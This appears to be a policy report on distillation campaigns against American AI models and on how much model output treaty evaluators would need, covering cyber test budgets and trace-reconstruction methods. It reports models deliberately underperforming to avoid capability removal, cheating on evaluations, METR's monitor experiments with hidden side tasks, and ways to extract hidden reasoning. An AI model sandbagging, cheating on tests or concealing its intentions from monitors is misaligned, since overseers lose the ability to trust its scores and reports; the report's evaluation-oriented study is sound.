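OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, so a customer who does this breaks a contract, but distillation is not in itself a crime. Helen Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, describes the campaigns this way in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She adds that distillation might count as taking trade secrets if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. According to Fudan University, no clear precedent settles whether training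 on a competitor's outputs infringes its intellectual property.

The way a distiller gets access to a model may be criminal even if training on its answers is not. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Export law is less useful to the models' owners. The Commerce Department does not count answers sent over an API as controlled goods, so putting a reseller on its trade blacklist may not stop American companies from serving it. A House committee unanimously approved a bill against this kind of extraction in April 2026.

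### How much the campaigns helped

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. CNAS makes the fullest argument for taking the campaigns that seriously. It notes that the Chinese companies are technically skilled, compete in a ruthless market, and have put considerable money and effort into getting American models' answers. If distillation weren't worthwhile, CNAS writes, the campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error". Some Chinese researchers also describe a dependence. Wang Xiang of Fudan University, for example, has said that Chinese AI companies must break free from their "reliance on shortcuts".

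CNAS also notes that China has relatively few firms that sell expert-written training data or practice environments for reinforcement learning, so its developers may be getting such material from American models. The American provider's chips generate the answers, so Chinese developers can keep their own scarce chips for other uses. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can pay for one expensive answer and train on it repeatedly.

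The last part of the argument concerns volume. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who writes Interconnects, estimated that the exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. CNAS says that even divided among three companies, this is orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. But the companies' shares were far from equal, so applying Lambert's assumption to each company, and to Alibaba's later campaign, gives uneven totals.

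| Company | Exchanges (millions) | Estimated tokens (billions) | Compared with R1's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 1.5–3.8 | 0.2–0.6 times |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 | 34–85 | 5–13 times |
| MiniMax | 13 | 130–325 | 20–51 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 | 288–720 | 45–113 times |

The comparison supports CNAS's claim for MiniMax and Alibaba, and to a lesser extent for Moonshot. It does not support the claim for DeepSeek, whose recorded use of Claude was smaller than one R1-sized dataset. The estimate also depends on the assumed length of an exchange. If the average were 1,000 tokens, every figure would be at most a tenth of the one shown. Not every token ends up in a training set either, since developers often use many of a model's output tokens to clean existing data and keep only a small part of the result.

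Lambert drew a more cautious conclusion from his estimate than CNAS did. He called the impact of the three campaigns "very mixed". He expected DeepSeek's queries to have a negligible effect on its next model, and thought a small team had probably made them without much of the company knowing. He thought the amounts that Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but he would not call distillation a crucial factor in Chinese models' abilities. Using another model's answers well is itself a research problem, and researchers have often found that a particular teacher model unexpectedly made their student model worse.

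Toner considers the evidence of distillation strong and its benefit real, but she thinks it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She told the Senate committee that several other factors matter at least as much, including innovation and other forms of theft. Kyle Chan (2026), who studies China at the Brookings Institution, testified that the campaigns do not fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to published work on making models cheaper to run, such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the computation and memory a model needs. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations gave Reuters a similar account, crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well as distillation. DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment, which greatly improved a model's mathematics without examples from any teacher, is consistent with their view.

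The timing of China's progress fits the sceptics' view somewhat better, though it does not settle the matter. SCSP charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 tests. The American lead shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The agencies trace the campaigns back to late 2024, so the campaigns overlap with only the last few months of that decline. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, although several campaigns were under way that year. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 was only 5 points ahead of Kimi K3, which Moonshot allegedly trained on Fable 5's answers.

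Earlier campaigns may have gone undetected, and the lead might have grown faster in 2025 without distillation. SCSP warns that the narrowing of the gap does not prove what caused it.

### What would settle the question

The most direct test, according to CNAS, would be to train the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. This would require the developer's starting model, its private training data and the distilled answers, none of which outsiders have. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

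Comparing finished models is easier but gives ambiguous results. Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this pattern, because skills in science and programming may be easier to copy, but Chinese developers may also have chosen to spend limited resources on the most useful skills. CNAS concedes that nobody can use test scores to tell the two explanations apart.

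Smaller experiments could narrow the range of plausible answers. Researchers could train copies of an open Chinese model on increasing amounts of Claude's output in long coding tasks, and compare the gains with those from using the same amount of computing for reinforcement learning. CNAS recommends controlled experiments of this general kind, and closer study of the resellers' trade and of what Chinese developers tell each other. Research on the resellers would improve estimates of how much data the companies collected, but not of how much it helped them. The companies probably know more, since developers commonly test a new dataset on small models before using it in a large training run.

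Until such evidence appears, the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy goes further than the public record supports. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that tens of millions of exchanges gave some Chinese developers useful help with coding and long tasks, the skills they mostly asked about.

### The same queries under a treaty

The companies that Anthropic accused spread their queries over tens of thousands of accounts to avoid notice. A treaty evaluator would not need fake accounts or resellers, because it could send just as many queries through a single account if the model's owner allowed it. The owner would protect itself by knowing who sent every query and limiting the number.

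CNAS groups the signs of distillation into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who sends them, where they come from, and how the sender behaves over time. Resellers can obscure all of these except what the prompts ask for. If the queries came from a treaty evaluator, the model's owner would have all four kinds and could trace any suspicious query to the people responsible.

Deciding which queries are suspicious would be harder. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts, concentrated on a few skills that are valuable for training. A legitimate test of a dangerous capability can look much the same, with hundreds of questions on one subject in one format, each asked several times. An owner would therefore do better to agree with the evaluator in advance on the kinds of query the test requires. The owner could, for instance, forbid using the model to grade other models' answers.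 DeepSeek allegedly used Claude this way, and few tests of dangerous capabilities need it.

The campaigns also give a rough idea of how large a cap on exchanges could be. If Lambert is right about DeepSeek, even 150,000 varied exchanges would do little to improve the general abilities of a leading developer's next model. Because targeted answers are more useful than assorted ones, a cap would have to limit exchanges on each subject as well as the total.

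A cap on the evaluator would not stop companies in the evaluator's country from querying released models through resellers. It would matter most before release, when resellers cannot yet offer the model. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests how much companies that copy models value early access. An evaluator that tests a model for several weeks before release would have a longer head start than any of these companies had.

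## How many queries a thorough evaluation makes

An owner has to know how many queries a thorough test needs before it can cap a foreign evaluator's access. The most demanding tests, in which a model works alone on a long task, can use billions of tokens. Most of these tokens are text that the model reads, but to train a rival, a copyist needs text that the model writes.

### The British cyber tests

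The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network that an attacker must explore and take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. The model works as an agent, which means it writes a command, software runs it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed the attack three times and got through 22 steps on average.

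AISI tests narrower skills with capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Recent models get five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the easier tasks and 50 million on the harder ones. These limits count every token the model reads or writes, including its reasoning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used data from 71 of the tasks with the 50 million token limit.

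Ten attempts at The Last Ones can therefore use up to 1 billion tokens, and five attempts at each of the 71 tasks can use up to 17.75 billion. The real totals are lower, partly because an attempt ends when the model succeeds. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of about $10 per attempt with the 50-million-token limit, and a maximum below $60. If the most expensive attempt used all 50 million tokens, and tokens cost the same in every attempt, the average attempt used at least 8 million. If the average was about 10 million, the 355 attempts at the 71 tasks would use about 3.6 billion tokens.

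The number of attempts has stayed near ten as models have improved. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

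### Why a small budget understates a model

An owner might prefer to give a foreign evaluator a tenth of AISI's budget, but the evaluator would then probably underestimate the model. On AISI's narrower tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

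A larger token budget lets an agent try more approaches, correct its mistakes and attempt longer tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. At 80 per cent reliability, the best models could complete cyber tasks that would take a person about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when given 50 million.

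As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. An owner that halved the larger budget would halve the text it gave away and lower the measured success rate by only about 5 points. But if the owner cut the budget to 2 million tokens, an evaluator could easily conclude that the model was harmless.

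Even 100 million tokens may be too few. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found gains of up to 59 per cent between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. McFadyen and colleagues later found that three of five models were still improving at the limit on The Last Ones. The other two had levelled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too weak to get further and the newer version of Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

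Other subjects need much less. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens per question. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 percentage points. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit. An owner could reasonably offer a smaller token budget for medical questions than for a simulated cyberattack. Perhaps the same is true of biology questions, though HealthBench is only indirect evidence for that.

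The number of attempts matters as well as their length, particularly when an evaluator wants to show that a model lacks an ability. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten attempts with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. An evaluator that wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success needs 29 attempts, almost three times as many as AISI made. At 100 million tokens each, those attempts would use 2.9 billion tokens. For an ability that appears one time in a hundred, the evaluator needs 299 attempts and almost 30 billion tokens.

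### Two academic evaluations

Academic evaluations cover more models and tasks but use far fewer tokens per attempt. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine sets of tasks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens of records. That is about 115,000 tokens per attempt and 280 million per model. The per-model figure is little more than a quarter of what AISI allows one model for The Last Ones.

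In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents delegate parts of a task to other models. They ran 11 models on the same 425 tasks under five conditions, which differed mainly in what the agent knew about the other models. This made 2,125 attempts per model and 23,375 in all.

Both teams released their records, so anyone, including a developer in a rival state, can already download thousands of attempts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This makes a treaty evaluator's transcripts less valuable, but only for models already on sale.

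### Counting only what the model writes

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each time an agent takes a step, the software has to send the model the whole history again, including the instructions, its earlier commands and all the results. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, of which the model wrote 200. After ten steps, the model has read 45,000 tokens and written 2,000, or about 4 per cent of all tokens read and written. After 100 steps, it has read 4.95 million and written 20,000, or 0.4 per cent.

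*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) measured the token use of four leading models on 200 office tasks, such as preparing a report from blueprints, maps and spreadsheets. Claude Fable 5.2 used 40.48 million tokens per task but wrote only 379,000 of them, or 0.94 per cent. It took about 129 steps per task, and at each step it read about 311,000 tokens and wrote 2,900. The other models wrote between 1 and 1.8 per cent of their tokens. Between 93.7 and 97.7 per cent of the input came from a cache, a store of text the system had already processed. Repeated input is therefore cheap for the evaluator, and it gives someone trying to copy the model no new information.

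At Fable's ratio, the billion tokens of ten full attempts at The Last Ones would include about 9.4 million written tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces averaged 6,131 tokens, so 9.4 million tokens would equal about 1,500 traces. An owner who counted all billion tokens as training text would estimate 163,000 traces, more than a hundred times too many.

But Fable's ratio may be too low for AISI's tests. Singh and colleagues let the history grow to up to 700,000 tokens before the software condensed it. McFadyen and colleagues replaced older steps with a summary once the history passed 130,000 tokens, and AISI's cyber tests used a similar method. If the history averaged 70,000 tokens and the model still wrote 2,900 per step, the written share would be about 4 per cent. The table uses three possible shares for AISI's tests.

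| Test | Total tokens | Traces if the model writes 0.94% | If it writes 1.8% | If it writes 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, ten attempts at the full limit | 1 billion | 1,500 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| Narrower tasks, 355 attempts averaging 10 million tokens | 3.55 billion | 5,400 | 10,600 | 23,200 |
| Narrower tasks, 355 attempts at the full limit | 17.75 billion | 27,100 | 53,200 | 115,800 |

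These estimates are proportional to the number of tokens used and the share the model writes, and inversely proportional to trace length. If traces averaged 3,000 tokens, the first figure would be about 3,100 instead of 1,500, for the same amount of text. The estimates also assume that the evaluator can read the model's reasoning. Reasoning made up about three quarters of what Fable wrote, so without it the 1,500 would fall to about 370.

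The narrower tasks give away more text than the long attack because they involve so many attempts. An owner that looked only at the long attack, with its 100-million limit, would miss most of the text it was giving away.

### How this compares with distillation

The s1 student needed only 1,000 examples, and ten attempts at The Last Ones yield more text than 1,000 traces of R1's average length. But they yield less than 1 per cent of the 4.3 billion tokens in DeepSeek's set of 800,000 examples. The narrower tasks would add another 1 to 3 per cent of DeepSeek's total at 10 million tokens per attempt, or 4 to 17 per cent if every attempt reached the limit. A thorough cyber evaluation therefore yields far too little text to improve a leading model overall, but the amount of text alone doesn't rule out copying a particular skill.

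The distillation campaigns are harder to compare because Anthropic counted exchanges rather than tokens. If each step of an agent counts as one exchange, a billion tokens is about 3,200 exchanges at Fable's average, or 13,700 with the shorter history. DeepSeek allegedly made 150,000 exchanges with Claude and MiniMax 13 million. Ten attempts at The Last Ones would then equal between 2 and 9 per cent of DeepSeek's campaign and at most about 0.1 per cent of MiniMax's. The narrower tasks would add between 11,000 and 49,000 exchanges at 10 million tokens per attempt. At the full limit they could add up to 243,000, more than DeepSeek's campaign but under 2 per cent of MiniMax's.

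An exchange in one of those campaigns may have been longer or shorter than an agent's step, so these percentages are rougher than the estimates of text. That uncertainty hardly matters for MiniMax's campaign, because the gap between it and an evaluation is so wide, but it could easily reverse the comparison with DeepSeek's.

### Whether test transcripts make good training data

The comparison so far treats every written token as equally useful for copying a model, but the text from ten attacks on one network is much less varied than 1,500 solutions to different problems. A student model trained on attacks against The Last Ones might mainly learn about that network. The narrower suite covers more skills, including reverse engineering and attacks on websites, but it has only 71 tasks.

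Repeated attempts still have some value, because a copyist can keep the successful ones and discard the rest. An evaluator doesn't need to sort them, because the test software already records whether the model found the flag or completed the next step. Long successful attempts are also the kind of material that MiniMax and Moonshot allegedly wanted from Claude, since they show how a model plans, uses tools and recovers from errors.

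An owner cannot easily solve this by forbidding the evaluator to read the transcripts, because scores alone can mislead. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that had looked up a test's answers online instead of solving the problems. They also discovered a serious fault in one of their own agent programs only after paying for the tests. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 transcripts that revealed refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can make a capable model look weak. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

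A narrow test is least reassuring when the dangerous skill is itself worth copying. A state might want its own models to break into foreign networks, and the evaluator would hold worked examples of such break-ins, produced with the model's safeguards switched off. In AISI's hardest test, the OpenAI models found routes into the network that nobody had planted. Narrow sets of answers worked well in the 2023 experiments with ChatGPT, but it is uncertain how far such results carry over to long cyberattacks.

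The evaluator's state may also be close to having the skill already. AISI found in 2026 that two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Copying might then save that state a few months, but a few months can matter a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's hardest network, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in every completed run.

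### Training prompts disguised as tests

A dishonest evaluator could collect much better training data than the transcripts of honest tests by adding questions chosen for that purpose and presenting them as part of the evaluation. The budget for one long agent test would cover a very large number of these questions, because the model does not have to reread its history repeatedly to answer a single question.

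Suppose an owner allows a billion tokens for The Last Ones, and the evaluator spends them instead on mathematics problems of 200 tokens each, with answers as long as R1's traces. Each problem and its answer use about 6,330 tokens, so the evaluator gets about 158,000 full solutions. An honest evaluator who spent the same budget on The Last Ones would get as much text as 1,500 to 6,500 traces. A dishonest evaluator would need only 0.6 per cent of the budget to collect 1,000 solutions, enough for a set like s1's.

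A limit on total tokens is therefore a poor defence. The owner should limit the tokens that the model writes, with a separate limit for each subject. Two tests like The Last Ones and the 71 narrower tasks would use about 5.6 billion tokens, assuming 10 million per attempt at the narrower tasks. If the model wrote 0.94 to 4 per cent of those tokens, it would write between 52 million and 222 million. A cap near the top of that range would give an honest evaluator enough tokens, while limiting the text the model writes to about 5 per cent of what DeepSeek used for its 800,000 examples.

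The cap would still allow some 36,000 solutions to mathematics problems, so the owner also has to check what the evaluator is doing. One simple check is to compare how many tokens the model writes with how many it reads. In an agent test the model writes a few per cent of the total, but in the example with mathematics problems it writes about 97 per cent. The evaluator could hide this by padding its questions with irrelevant text, but the owner would see the padding in its records. The check would not work for tests that legitimately consist of single questions. Such tests can also yield a lot of written text from a small budget. For example, five attempts at each of 100 questions, with 16,000 tokens per attempt, use only 8 million tokens, but the model may write most of them. That is nearly as much text as the lower estimate for ten attacks on The Last Ones.

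### Agreeing on prompts without revealing them

Evaluators have good reason to keep their tests private, even though agreeing on every prompt in advance would let the owner reject any that looked like training material. Singh and colleagues, for example, withhold their 200 tasks because a developer could train a model on them, and have published ten separate tasks as samples. Under a treaty, an owner that had seen the tasks might instead train its model to fail them.

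The evaluator could instead give the owner a cryptographic fingerprint of each prompt before testing began. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal the text but would change if the text changed. The owner could then check that the evaluator had sent only those prompts. To find out whether the prompts were suitable, the owner could pick some at random for the evaluator to reveal and discard before the test.

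This would work well for a large set of questions. If 100 of 1,000 prompts were disguised training material, and the owner could recognise such material, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. If only ten were disguised, the chance would fall to about 26 per cent, but ten answers would be of little use to someone copying the model. The method suits AISI's tests less well. Revealing 30 of 71 tasks would ruin much of the suite, and a simulated network takes too much work to build for an evaluator to discard it.

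For agent tests, the opening prompt is also only a small part of what the model reads. The rest comes from the simulated network, where an evaluator could place a file full of mathematics problems and tell the agent to solve them. The fingerprint would therefore have to cover the whole simulation, including its files and software. After the test, when secrecy mattered less, the owner could inspect a copy of the simulation and compare it with the owner's record of what the model had read and written. This could deter evaluators from cheating, but it could not undo any cheating that had already happened.

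### Stopping once the answer is clear

Evaluators can also reduce the text they receive by ending a test as soon as the result is clear. Most tests use a fixed number of attempts per task, even when the first few leave little doubt. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues) argues for deciding whether to continue as the results come in. AISI's testing software already allows this, and AISI's *Early Stopping* gives the example of skipping the remaining attempts at a question that a model has consistently got right or wrong.

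AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a more careful tool that AISI has since released. As results arrive, the tool estimates the range in which the model's true score probably lies, and it stops testing early if that range becomes narrow enough or stops changing. It does this for both single tasks and groups of tasks, so that the remaining attempts go where the result is still uncertain.

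In a trial reported in *Knowing When to Stop*, the method removed between 57 and 97 per cent of the planned attempts across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. Each test had 200 questions with ten attempts planned at each, so this would leave between 60 and 860 of the 2,000 attempts. These were public tests of subjects such as mathematics, science and writing, where most of the attempts were probably redundant. An evaluator that plans only ten attempts at a simulated attack has much less to cut.

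Stopping early is also riskiest for rare abilities, because a treaty evaluator may be looking for a single success. Optstop requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent. In such cases the evaluator may need the hundreds of attempts calculated earlier, and the owner cannot expect a stopping rule to reduce that number by much.

A treaty could reduce the number of queries further if its rule depended only on whether a model can complete a certain attack, because the evaluator could then stop after the first success. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time would need about three attempts on average instead of ten, and the evaluator would obtain one successful transcript instead of three. A model that never succeeds would still have to make all ten attempts, but its transcripts would contain no complete attack to copy.

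## Showing reasoning traces to evaluators

About three quarters of the text Claude Fable 5.2 wrote in the office tasks was reasoning. An owner could therefore withhold most of what someone trying to copy the model wants by showing an evaluator only its actions and answers. But the evaluator would then struggle to tell whether the model scored poorly because it lacks the ability, refused the task, or deliberately underperformed, since its answers can look much the same in all three cases.

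The main American developers show customers at most a summary of a model's reasoning, partly to prevent distillation, but some outside evaluators have received the full traces. A foreign state's evaluator needs the traces as much as any other evaluator does, but its government could use them for distillation, just as a rival developer could.

### What evaluators learn from traces

METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, had an AI model review GPT-5's reasoning during its 2025 evaluation. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically, and exposed many cases of cheating. The worry about underperformance was reasonable, since Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 would sometimes deliberately do worse on a test to avoid having its capabilities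 removed.

Evaluators have since received traces from more companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning.

Cheating can make a model's score almost meaningless. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it estimated how long a person would need for the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. Some of the cheating left evidence in the model's actions, such as code that revealed a task's hidden tests. But METR, which had the raw traces, also observed the model reasoning about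 the test environment.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measured how much traces help. METR gave an agent an ordinary task and a secret second one, such as installing software with a known security flaw. Another model, the monitor, read the record without being told about the secret task and rated how suspicious it looked. METR set the threshold for flagging a run so that monitors wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent ones. When monitors could not read GPT-5's reasoning, they caught it in an average of 52 per cent of the runs where it completed the secret task. When they could, they caught it in 80 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six main tasks and nine secret ones, but OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also reports that monitoring actions and outputs alone works far worse than monitoring the reasoning.

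Traces are better at revealing bad behaviour than at ruling it out. METR found that when a model had to reason to exploit a clue, its trace almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice. A model that can fail a question without reasoning may leave no such evidence. A developer could also train a model to write innocent-looking traces. METR was reassured by OpenAI's practice of not training against the reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. A treaty evaluator would have to trust a rival's claim that it had avoided such training or examine how the rival had trained the model.

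### What customers can see

Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning to customers, but with the Claude 4 models Anthropic switched to summaries written by a separate model. Customers who needed the full text could ask Anthropic's sales team, according to the company's *Extended thinking*. Anthropic now says in its documentation that customers never see the raw reasoning, and that some models omit even the summary by default.

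Developers hide reasoning traces partly to prevent distillation. Zhang and colleagues add that the traces may contain private information, the developer's safety policies or its standing instructions to the model.

Hiding the traces has not always worked. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they had recovered hidden reasoning from the services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and had disclosed the weakness to the companies.

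Anthropic has changed how its service handles conversations that contain hidden reasoning, to make distillation harder. Weak evidence also suggests that newer services reveal less of this reasoning. *RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three published recovery methods, tried on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in October, recovered no reasoning. However, the tests used only one or two questions and reached Claude through a relay service, whose own restrictions may explain the result.

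An owner therefore can't assume that a rival already has its traces or that the rival lacks them. But a rival that can write good substitutes may not need them.

### Reconstructing a trace from an answer

A trace gives a student model much more to learn from than an answer does. R1's traces run to thousands of tokens, and training corrects the student's prediction at each one. The student can learn to break a problem into steps, try an approach and check the result. If it sees only short answers, it learns to write short answers, even to problems it can't solve without working through them.

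Zhang and colleagues developed a method called trace inversion, which produces substitute traces in three stages:

1. The copyist collects questions, traces and answers from an open model whose reasoning is visible. It condenses each trace into a summary like those that commercial services provide, then trains an "inversion model" to write the full trace from the question, summary and answer.
2. The copyist puts new questions to the target model, whose traces are hidden. It gives the target's answers and summaries to the inversion model, which writes a plausible trace for each.
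3. The copyist trains a student on the questions, the reconstructed traces and the target's answers.

In one example, the problem was to find the number k that makes k(1, 2) + (−3, 2) parallel to (1, 2) − 3(−3, 2). GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model, returned a short derivation of k = −1/3 and a summary that did little more than list the steps. The inversion model expanded these into a long trace that set up and solved the proportion, then considered whether the vectors might point in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 mini may have reasoned quite differently, but someone copying it only needs a trace that trains the student model well.

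The researchers used 10,000 questions to train the inversion model and another 10,000 to query GPT-5.4 mini, which cost about $173. They tried both R1 and a much weaker R1 student with 1.5 billion weights as the open model that supplied traces for the first stage. The final students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. JEEBench tests physics, chemistry and mathematics.

| Training material | Qwen, MATH500 (%) | Qwen, JEEBench (%) | Llama, MATH500 (%) | Llama, JEEBench (%) |
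|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
| Its summaries and answers | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Traces reconstructed with the weak model's help | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
| Traces reconstructed with R1's help | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| R1's own traces and answers, without GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

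Llama scored 42.1 per cent on MATH500 before any training and 52.4 per cent after training on reconstructed traces, a gain of about 10 points. Training on summaries and answers lowered its score to 16.4 per cent, so the 36-point gap between the two trained versions overstates the benefit of the reconstructed traces. R1's own traces, which anyone can download, raised Llama's score by 17.5 points, so a copyist training Llama would have done better to use those than GPT-5.4 mini.

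Qwen did slightly better on MATH500 with the reconstructed traces than with R1's, and equally well on JEEBench. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini are about equally good at such problems, which makes this result less surprising. Zhang and colleagues expect trace inversion to help most when the target is much stronger than any model whose traces the copyist can read. In the runs that relied on the weak model, which come closest to that situation, the students beat their untrained scores by 0.2 to 6.2 points. Neither student improved at programming, whichever model had helped with the reconstruction.

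A larger campaign might achieve more. Qwen scored 67 per cent on MATH500 when the researchers used 5,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini and 80.8 per cent when they used 15,000. But the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini provides little evidence that trace inversion can give a copyist abilities it could not have obtained from open models.

### Whether real traces are worth more

If reconstructed traces work nearly as well as real ones, hiding traces protects little and the owner loses little by showing them to an evaluator. If real traces are much better training data, the owner could lose a lot by showing them. A fair test has to compare the two, which requires a target whose real traces are available, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with R1 as the target and pretended that its traces were hidden. The figures below come from runs in which the inversion model had learned only from the weak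 model.

| Student and test | Before training (%) | Reconstructed from answers alone (%) | Reconstructed from answers and summaries (%) | R1's real traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 71.2 | 66.4 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen, JEEBench | 28.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.9 | 26.2 | 30.9 | 33.2 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 42.1 | 44.8 | 50.2 | 59.6 |
| Llama, JEEBench | 16.6 | 16.3 | 24.2 | 23.8 |
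| Llama, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.1 | 9.2 | 8.8 | 9.8 |

Traces reconstructed with summaries improved Qwen on JEEBench and programming, and Llama on MATH500, about half as much as real traces did. On JEEBench, Llama did as well with the reconstructed traces as with the real ones. The other two rows are not much use for this comparison, because real traces barely helped Qwen on MATH500, for which its developer may already have optimised it, and made Llama worse at programming.

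When the inversion model had only R1's answers and not the summaries, no student gained more than 2.7 points, and several got worse. In this experiment, hiding the raw traces but publishing summaries would have denied a copyist roughly half the benefit, and hiding both would have denied nearly all of it.

A newer method needs no summaries and appears to work much better. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) used traces from four families of open models to train a single inversion model to prefer each real trace to imitations that other models wrote for the same question and response. A student model with 1.5 billion weights improved more when trained on the reconstructed traces than on the real ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. With DeepSeek as the target, for example, its MATH500 score rose from 15 per cent to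 33.2 per cent with reconstructed traces and to 23 per cent with real ones.

These results do not strongly support showing evaluators everything, because the comparisons are not very informative. Four of the ten wins came on GPQA, a science test whose questions normally offer four options, and every student scored below 20 per cent on it, worse than guessing. On grade-school mathematics, real and reconstructed traces won two comparisons each. Reconstructed traces won all four comparisons on MATH500, but one of those wins was by two problems out of 500, and each score came from a single run. The same researchers also tried Zhang and colleagues' method with their own small student, and it performed far worse than the newer method, so results of this kind seem to depend heavily on the details of the experiment.

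A very small student model may also be a poor guide to what a state could do. Real traces often contain false starts, while reconstructed ones tend to go straight to an answer the inversion model already has. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this directness explains why reconstructions sometimes outperform R1's real traces. A larger student might learn something useful from the false starts, such as how to notice a mistake and recover from it.

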